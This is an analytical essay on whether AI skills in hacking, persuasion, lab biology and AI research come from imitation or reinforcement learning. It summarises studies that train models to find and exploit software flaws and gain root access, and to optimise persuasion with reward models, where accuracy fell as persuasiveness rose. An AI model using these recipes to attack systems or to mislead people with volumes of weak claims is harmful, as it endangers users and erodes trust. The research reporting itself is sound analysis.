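In December 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The model had met OpenAI's warning level on all three of its benchmarks and passed 12 of 15 range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In a separate test by Irregular, which involved planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, the model solved none of the challenges.

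On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark's security flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Because of those protections, this is stronger evidence of hacking ability than success on an undefended range. However,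 OpenAI doesn't mention a security team trying to stop the attacks.

The two classifications, made seven months apart, rest on different standards of evidence. In February, OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had reached High, whereas in September it had concluded that a model had reached Critical. The dates are therefore only a rough guide to how fast the ability grew.

### By-product or targeted training

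Anthropic has given the clearest statement that hacking skill can arise without targeted training. Carlini and colleagues write that "we did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks through the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview on 157.

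By contrast, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes GPT‑5.3‑Codex as the first model that OpenAI has "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The announcement doesn't say how much of this training there was, or whether it used imitation, RL or both.

Millidge suspects that Anthropic did much the same. He thinks Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious RL on attacking and defending software, because its hacking scores rose far more than most of its other scores. In his view, a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill, not from a larger pretraining run. He stresses that he has no inside information, and he doesn't discuss Anthropic's denial, which came out four days before his essay.

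A sharp rise is weaker evidence of targeted training than Millidge suggests, because small improvements at each step multiply, as in the 20-step calculation. If each ExploitGym attack took ten independent steps, success at each step would have risen only from 66% for Opus 4.6 to 84% for Mythos Preview. General progress in programming could plausibly produce that gain. The tasks vary and their steps aren't independent, so this calculation shows only that a tenfold jump doesn't require a tenfold improvement in the underlying skills.

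Anthropic's denial is also compatible with a good deal of relevant training. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both attacking and fixing software. Someone who repairs a security flaw has to understand what an attacker could do with it. A model could learn much of this through RL on finding and fixing bugs, even if none of its training tasks involved an attack.

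So even if hacking ability was a by-product, it didn't necessarily come from imitation. Laboratories now train models in programming and autonomous work partly by RL, and gains in those skills may have carried over to hacking. That would count against the strongest version of Toby Ord's prediction that gains from RL stay narrow, although skills transfer more easily between tasks as similar as programming and hacking.

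OpenAI's own results don't show a clear leap from direct training. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on capture-the-flag tasks in the launch announcement, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But in the system card, OpenAI found no material change when it counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded (pass@12). OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the first comparison allowed. If it allowed only one, the new model had become more reliable without solving a wider range of tasks, as in many RL experiments on mathematics. The larger gain was on the ranges, where sustained work matters most. In Irregular's tests, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, again with different software.

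GPT-5.5 makes the comparison between the companies even harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that sceptics have pointed to GPT-5.5, which scores about the same as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI had trained at least one earlier model directly on security, so the two companies may have reached similar results in different ways.

Some of the skill, whatever its source, goes beyond repeating known attacks. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years, in a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000. It did better than everyone who had examined the code, but it wasn't compared with experts who had the same time and money. Mythos Preview also carried out an attack that Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench, had discussed with another specialist and both had dismissed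 as too complex. There was no public information on that technique, but the model may still have combined methods that people had described separately, which imitation can in principle teach.

### Training open models on security tasks

Researchers can measure what each training stage adds when they use open models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used imitation alone. Two existing models attempted contest tasks, and the researchers kept records of 486 successful attempts, covering 274 tasks. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on those records.

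*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation and RL to train a model to gain full control of a Linux computer from a limited account. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 records of successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, then applied RL. The reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure, with a bonus for quick successes. The final test had 12 scenarios with 10 runs each, and they kept its specific programs, passwords and file locations out of the training tasks.

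| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before security training | 40.8% |
| After imitation | 79.2% |
| After imitation and RL | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

Imitation added 38 percentage points to the success rate and RL added 14, but RL removed about two-thirds of the remaining failures. Even when limited to five rounds, the trained model succeeded 78.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. No people took the test, but two professional security testers judged the scenarios representative of real work.

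The split doesn't show that imitation was necessary for most of the gain. The starting model already succeeded in two runs out of five, so RL might have produced part of the 38 points if RL had come first. The model's teacher may also have gained some of its skill through RL.

The trained model failed in only one scenario, which involved a type of weakness that the researchers had left out of training. It failed 8 of 120 runs, so it must have succeeded in two of its ten attempts at that scenario and in every attempt at the other 11. This suggests that the model improved most on tasks similar to those it trained on, but a single scenario can't show how general the pattern is.

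In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's LLM-Core team used RL at a much larger scale, combining security tasks with programming, office work and visual tasks in a single run. The larger of its two models has about a trillion parameters, and its RL stage cost $2.6 million. That model's score on Xiaomi's own security benchmark rose steadily during training. Because the model practised all four kinds of task together, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the security tasks and how much carried over from programming.

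Xiaomi also published training environments and its RL software. Millidge had argued in April that others couldn't match Mythos Preview because they lacked practice environments and example solutions, not because their base models were too small. He expected open models to reach a similar level within a year. Rising scores on Xiaomi's own benchmark fit that forecast, but they don't show how close its models are to Mythos Preview.

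## Trials of persuasion

Persuasion, unlike hacking, has no reliable score for RL that is easy to obtain, but there is plenty of human text to imitate. AI already out-persuades experts in text conversations, although much of its lead comes from how quickly it can write. If imitation could not exceed human level, AI should struggle to out-persuade experts.

### How a persuasion trial works

Participants start by rating how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then assign them at random to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, which might chat about something other than politics. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings:

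$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

If both groups start at 45 and one finishes at 57 and the other at 47, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, so the effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but people's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the measured effect would usually be within 1.8 points of the true effect. With 100 in each, the margin would be 5.5 points, more than AI's measured lead over champion debaters.

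To compare AI with people, researchers also need human persuaders who do the same task through the same chat window. The result depends on how skilled these people are and whether they have a reason to try hard.

### Size, prompts and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and those with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive.

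| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute, same fine-tuning | 1.8 |
| Giving the model details about the person | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' finished models | 0.6 |

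To measure the effect of size, the researchers fine-tuned open models, most of them with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, on the same 100,000 conversations. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version released seven months earlier, though the two were probably the same size. That gap is slightly larger than the researchers would expect from 100 times as much pretraining compute. It must come from something in OpenAI's further training, but the experiment can't show whether that was imitation or RL.

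Personalizing the messages made them surprisingly little more persuasive, given how much people worry about AI tailoring messages to individuals. The researchers added the person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, and also trained models on details such as age, education and party, but no method added more than one point.

The experimenters prompted the model either to use one of several strategies or simply to be as persuasive as it could. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 under the simple instruction. Two techniques with a good reputation among researchers did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

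### A reward model for persuasion

The researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion. In the first, imitation, they fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this produced no detectable gain.

For the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model. It learned to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model wrote $k$ possible replies, with $k$ at least 12 in one experiment and 20 in another, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect:

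$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_k} \hat{r}(h, y_i)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $\hat r$ is the reward model's prediction.

This method uses a reward model, as RL from human preferences does, but no RL. The persuading model's parameters never change, so it doesn't improve from one conversation to the next. Choosing among replies can also favour only replies that the model already writes fairly often. A reply that the model would write 1% of the time turns up among 12 attempts about 11% of the time. RL could make the same reply almost certain and then build on it, but it would also have more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

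Choosing replies with a reward model raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. This somewhat understates the resources needed, because the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies. The gain was smaller for finished models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, perhaps because their replies varied less. All the candidates for a given reply followed the same assigned strategy, so a reward model that could also choose the strategy might have achieved more.

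AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the same research, attributes much of the gain to training "on validated examples of persuasive conversations". The examples were useful for learning to score replies, but training models to imitate them had no measurable benefit.

### More claims, more errors

The more factual claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across experimental conditions, and 75% among models that developers had finished.

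The researchers used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. A sample of these ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points.

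False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model trying to make many claims runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker ones.

An RL reward based only on changed opinions does not measure whether the claims are true. If stating 25 claims persuades people better than stating 10, RL would favour stating 25, even if the extra claims are often wrong.

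### Paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison between an AI model and people paid for successful persuasion. They recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. The persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a given answer. The researchers chose at random whether that answer was right or wrong, so they could tell whether persuasion had led someone towards the truth.

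| | With Claude | With a paid person |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Followed the persuader to the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed the persuader to the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time, so without persuasion, participants' answers would have matched a right suggestion about 70% of the time and a wrong one about 30%, or 50% overall. Compared with that baseline, Claude moved about 18% of answers toward its suggestions, and the paid persuaders moved about 10% toward theirs.

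Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of these arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who had caught a human persuader arguing for a wrong answer showed no such drop.

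DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform human persuaders overall, though it was better at leading participants to wrong answers. The researchers compared it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment, which is weaker evidence than randomly assigning participants to a human or the model. The paid persuaders were ordinary online workers, so the study shows that at least one model could beat motivated laypeople, but not that it could beat experts.

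### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three covered ten British policy proposals, and the people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which were told to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

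The researchers found their best lay persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

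| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, the most persuasive individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points on the agreement scale, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI.

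For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to study the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

The fourth experiment used real money. Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had already worked in research on political action, so its lead reflects their knowledge of persuasion as well as the model's ability.

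The canvassers and debaters also had to work in an unfamiliar medium, typing each message on the spot without pasting in prepared text or using their voices. The result shows that AI can out-persuade these experts in typed conversation, but it may not hold on a doorstep or a debating stage.

### How much comes from speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over each, while AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second. Given the number of replies each side sent, that comes to roughly 1,900 words per conversation from AI and 280 from a coached debater.

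To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down to about 92 seconds per reply and cut its replies to about 55 words. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

AI argued about as well as some of the world's best debaters when it had the same time and space. Its superhuman result came from being able to say much more. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, although the average number of claims also predicted which groups of human persuaders did better.

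Speed explained AI's lead in the 2026 experiments better than extreme words such as "completely" did. Liu, Salvi and colleagues had proposed that explanation after the quiz study, where such words accounted for some of Claude's advantage. In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer of them than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead.

A model's speed comes from running on fast chips, but training affects how the model uses that speed. In 2025, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The same instruction had less effect on the older version, so OpenAI's later training had probably made the model better at following it.

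### Reinforcement learning on simulated listeners

RL on persuasion would need far more conversations than these trials collected. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during its RL. Conversations in the 2026 policy trials typically lasted 14 minutes, so that many attempts with real people would take 1.2 million hours. Paying participants £12 an hour, as the researchers did, would cost about £15 million. A leading laboratory could afford that, but it would have to find the people and wait for their answers. Each answer would also be a noisy score, because opinions shift for many reasons.

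Researchers have therefore used language models as listeners. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a frozen Llama model with 8 billion. The listener gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the persuader was rewarded according to how far that position moved in its favour.

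RL raised the average movement over three rounds from 0.21 points to 0.38. Without training on this task, GPT-4o achieved 0.62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1 1.27. R1 had extensive RL training on mathematics and programming, but it is also a far larger model, so its lead doesn't show that RL made it persuasive.

The choice of listener mattered more than the RL did. Before training, the same small persuader moved the Llama listener by 0.21 points and a Mistral listener by 1.34. When simulated listeners differ this much, the size of an effect on any one of them is a poor guide to the effect on people. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read conversations and judge whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable, but did not try to persuade them.

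In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a listener, using 1,800 scenarios. The listener had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of being pushed, and was instructed to resist more if the persuader applied pressure or repeated an argument. The persuader received the largest reward if the listener accepted a proposal outright and the largest penalty if it refused.

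With a reward only at the end, all four attempts at a scenario often had the same result, so the model learned nothing from them. The researchers therefore measured the listener's attitude after every turn. They asked it three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal, in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never saw. For each question $k$ at turn $t$, they subtracted the listener's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The reward for the turn was half the change in the average:

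$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}, \qquad B_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}\right)$$

If the average rose from −0.4 to 0.2, for instance, the persuader earned 0.3 for that turn.

| Persuader | Full acceptance in 120 new scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted only | 25.8% |
| 4B model, RL with a reward at the end | 35.8% |
| 4B model, RL with rewards for attitude changes only | 19.2% |
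| 4B model, RL with both | 52.5% |

The trained model learned to ask about the listener's concerns first, then propose a specific plan and ask for a decision. Nobody had told it to use that order. It also did well with two listeners it hadn't trained with, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one model.

This shows that RL can teach a conversational strategy when the feedback is frequent enough. But the method depends on reading the listener's probabilities, which no one can do with a person. The researchers also wrote the rules by which the listener resisted, and tested the model on similar listeners. A model trained this way could have the same problem as the Diplomacy programs that cooperated well only with partners like themselves. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their results transfer to people.

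### Imitation and preferences, one stage at a time

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of one model on 835 Americans. Participants read short texts on ten issues but did not converse with the model. The model was a Llama with 8 billion parameters, already altered to refuse fewer requests.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing to write persuasive texts. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. In the third stage, preference optimisation, the model learned from pairs of arguments to favour the one that had changed more minds.

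| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| After conspiracy fine-tuning | 0.103 |
| After persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning produced a clear gain of 0.3 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about RL because the model learned from a fixed set of pairs, drawn from the same data as the fine-tuning, rather than by trying out new arguments and learning from readers' reactions. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% range for the added effect runs from about −0.05 to +0.06, and the top of that range is almost four-fifths of the gain from persuasive fine-tuning.

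The fine-tuning result seems to conflict with the 2025 experiments, where imitating persuasive conversations didn't help. The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference. The 2025 models could already hold a good conversation, whereas this model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so practice on ordinary arguments may have restored some of what it had lost. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is also out of line with the other trials and is a reason to treat the whole comparison with caution. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance.

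### How much reinforcement learning has contributed

The open models from 2025 come closest to a test of imitation alone. They learned from text and then from 100,000 sample conversations, but ChatGPT wrote those conversations, so a little of the effect of its RL may have passed to them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had an effect of about 6 points, and the trend with size implies about 9 points for the 405-billion-parameter one, before any selection by a reward model. Elite debaters achieved 8.3 points in 2026. The comparison is rough because the issues and control conversations were different, but it suggests that a large model can come close to expert level in typed argument almost entirely by imitation.

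The rest of AI's lead doesn't require RL on persuasion either. The instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points on average in 2025. Writing long replies instantly added 4.2 points in 2026, about as much as the whole lead over the coached debaters. The two gains overlap because the instruction works partly by producing more claims, so they can't be added together.

General RL probably helped as well. Every finished model in the 2026 trials came from a laboratory that uses RL, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that training after pretraining can matter a great deal. We don't know how much RL contributed, because the trials didn't compare any of these models with its own earlier stages. None of the trials with people tested a model that had learned by RL from its own successes and failures at changing minds.

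So RL aimed at persuasion seems to have been unnecessary for beating experts in text, which fits the expectation that RL adds least where human examples are plentiful. It may still have a lot to add, since AI only matched the coached debaters at human speed and length, and the results with simulated listeners suggest that RL could improve how a model asks questions and times a request.

### Lasting and high-stakes influence

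Most of the measured persuasion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance.

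A small lasting effect could still matter in a close election if a campaign got millions of people to talk with an AI. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on a policy conversation, and AISI considers it unclear to what extent people would choose to have such conversations outside a study.

The stakes were also low. Giving up part of an unexpected £1 is very different from handing over savings, changing a vote or breaking a rule at work. People may be harder to persuade when they have more to lose and have time to check claims or ask a friend. Participants in the trials were poor at spotting errors during the conversation. Whether they felt a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

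Several conversations might renew an effect before it fades, or they might make people wary, as the quiz takers became once they had caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer. All the persuaders in these trials were strangers to the people they talked to. A chatbot that someone has relied on every day for a year might have much more influence, but none of these trials measured that.

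## Biological work and AI research

In both laboratory biology and AI research, a computer can score some of the work but not all of it. A program can mark an answer to a biology question, but an experiment takes days and someone has to carry it out by hand. A program can also time training code in minutes, while an expert may need days to judge whether a research project found anything worth knowing. If slow or unclear feedback holds RL back, AI should be further ahead of people at answering questions and speeding up code than at bench work and research judgement.

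### Knowledge and bench skill

A model can learn much of what biologists know by imitating textbooks, papers and written procedures. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people rarely write down, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. A model can learn little of this from text, and practising in a laboratory is slow. If each attempt took a week, a company with 10,000 automated benches would need about ten years to make the 5.3 million attempts that R1-Zero made during RL.

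In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

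Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate to a quarter to raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

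In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that models probably helped a little, but may not have helped at all.

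Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone conveys bench skill better than reading instructions. But the results by task don't fit a simple division between book knowledge and bench skill. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the models seemed to help most with that task. On another core task, the models often made errors in technical analysis, which better training could correct without any practice at the bench.

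Beginners may also have asked the wrong questions or failed to notice wrong answers. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial can't separate the effects of imitation and RL. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the stronger models of 2026.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated its CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, as reached. It judged that the models had not reached CB-2, which covers novel weapons, but that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

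The models reached CB-1 but not CB-2, as we would expect if they learned biology mostly from existing text. But novel weapons would be harder to develop however a model was trained, so this is weak evidence about imitation and RL. The CB-1 judgement doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerned newer models and the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Caution may also lead developers to treat a threshold as reached, as it did with OpenAI's first "High" rating for hacking.

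### Code that a program can time

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times faster.

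Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room the starting code left for improvement, and that real training runs would not speed up as much. The human baseline is also only a few hours of one person's work. Still, the models went from slightly below that baseline to far above it in under a year, on a task whose score is an almost ideal reward for RL. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained the models on similar tasks.

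In a second project, Claude agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The method was open, but the scoring measure was fixed. It was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the performance the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

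The evidence that AI outperforms people is weaker for work without a fixed score. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model in November 2025 scored 51%. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, Claude would prefer its suggestions 42% of the time overall.

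### Research that an expert has to judge

A more demanding test is to give an agent a whole research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities language models can take on, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for their own use of the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

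The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Both authors found the agents' first ideas similar to their own but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do with disappointing results. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and settled for less interesting questions. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudged time because they had learned from human data. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but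 nobody in its training text worked that way. If so, the agents learned by imitation a human sense of how long work takes, which doesn't suit them.

Most of the same problems appeared in a second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the scores were low enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the conclusion.

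The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and its criticisms largely matched the experts'. If a model can recognise poor research before it can do good research, it could supply the missing reward for RL. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the result doesn't prove the reviewer has this ability, because a reviewer that rejected everything, good or bad, would have had the same record. Such a reviewer would also be useless for RL, which needs scores that differ.

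### How much of the research AI leads

Developers have also started to measure AI's part in their everyday research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

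Anthropic based the figure on its own records, such as messages between staff. As Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The share could also rise because staff delegate more, even if the models improve little at the hardest tasks.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), futurist and novelist Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's measurements on real research tasks as showing no clear improvement over time. These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's figure, which describes how staff and models divide the work at Anthropic, while OpenAI's data measures how often a model succeeds at a fixed set of tasks. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but calculates that the effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger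 for the process to sustain itself.

Neither measure directly shows how much faster research has become. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the company's acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR relied on a private capability index and other unpublished data, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

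### Can RL master AI research?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, debated this question in Patel's 2026 episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt thinks that once AI matches the best human researchers at AI research, it could produce four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. His argument starts with small tasks that a program can score, such as training a tiny language model as quickly as possible on eight chips or looking for a bug planted in training code. Developers can create a great many of these, and he expects the skills to carry over to larger projects.

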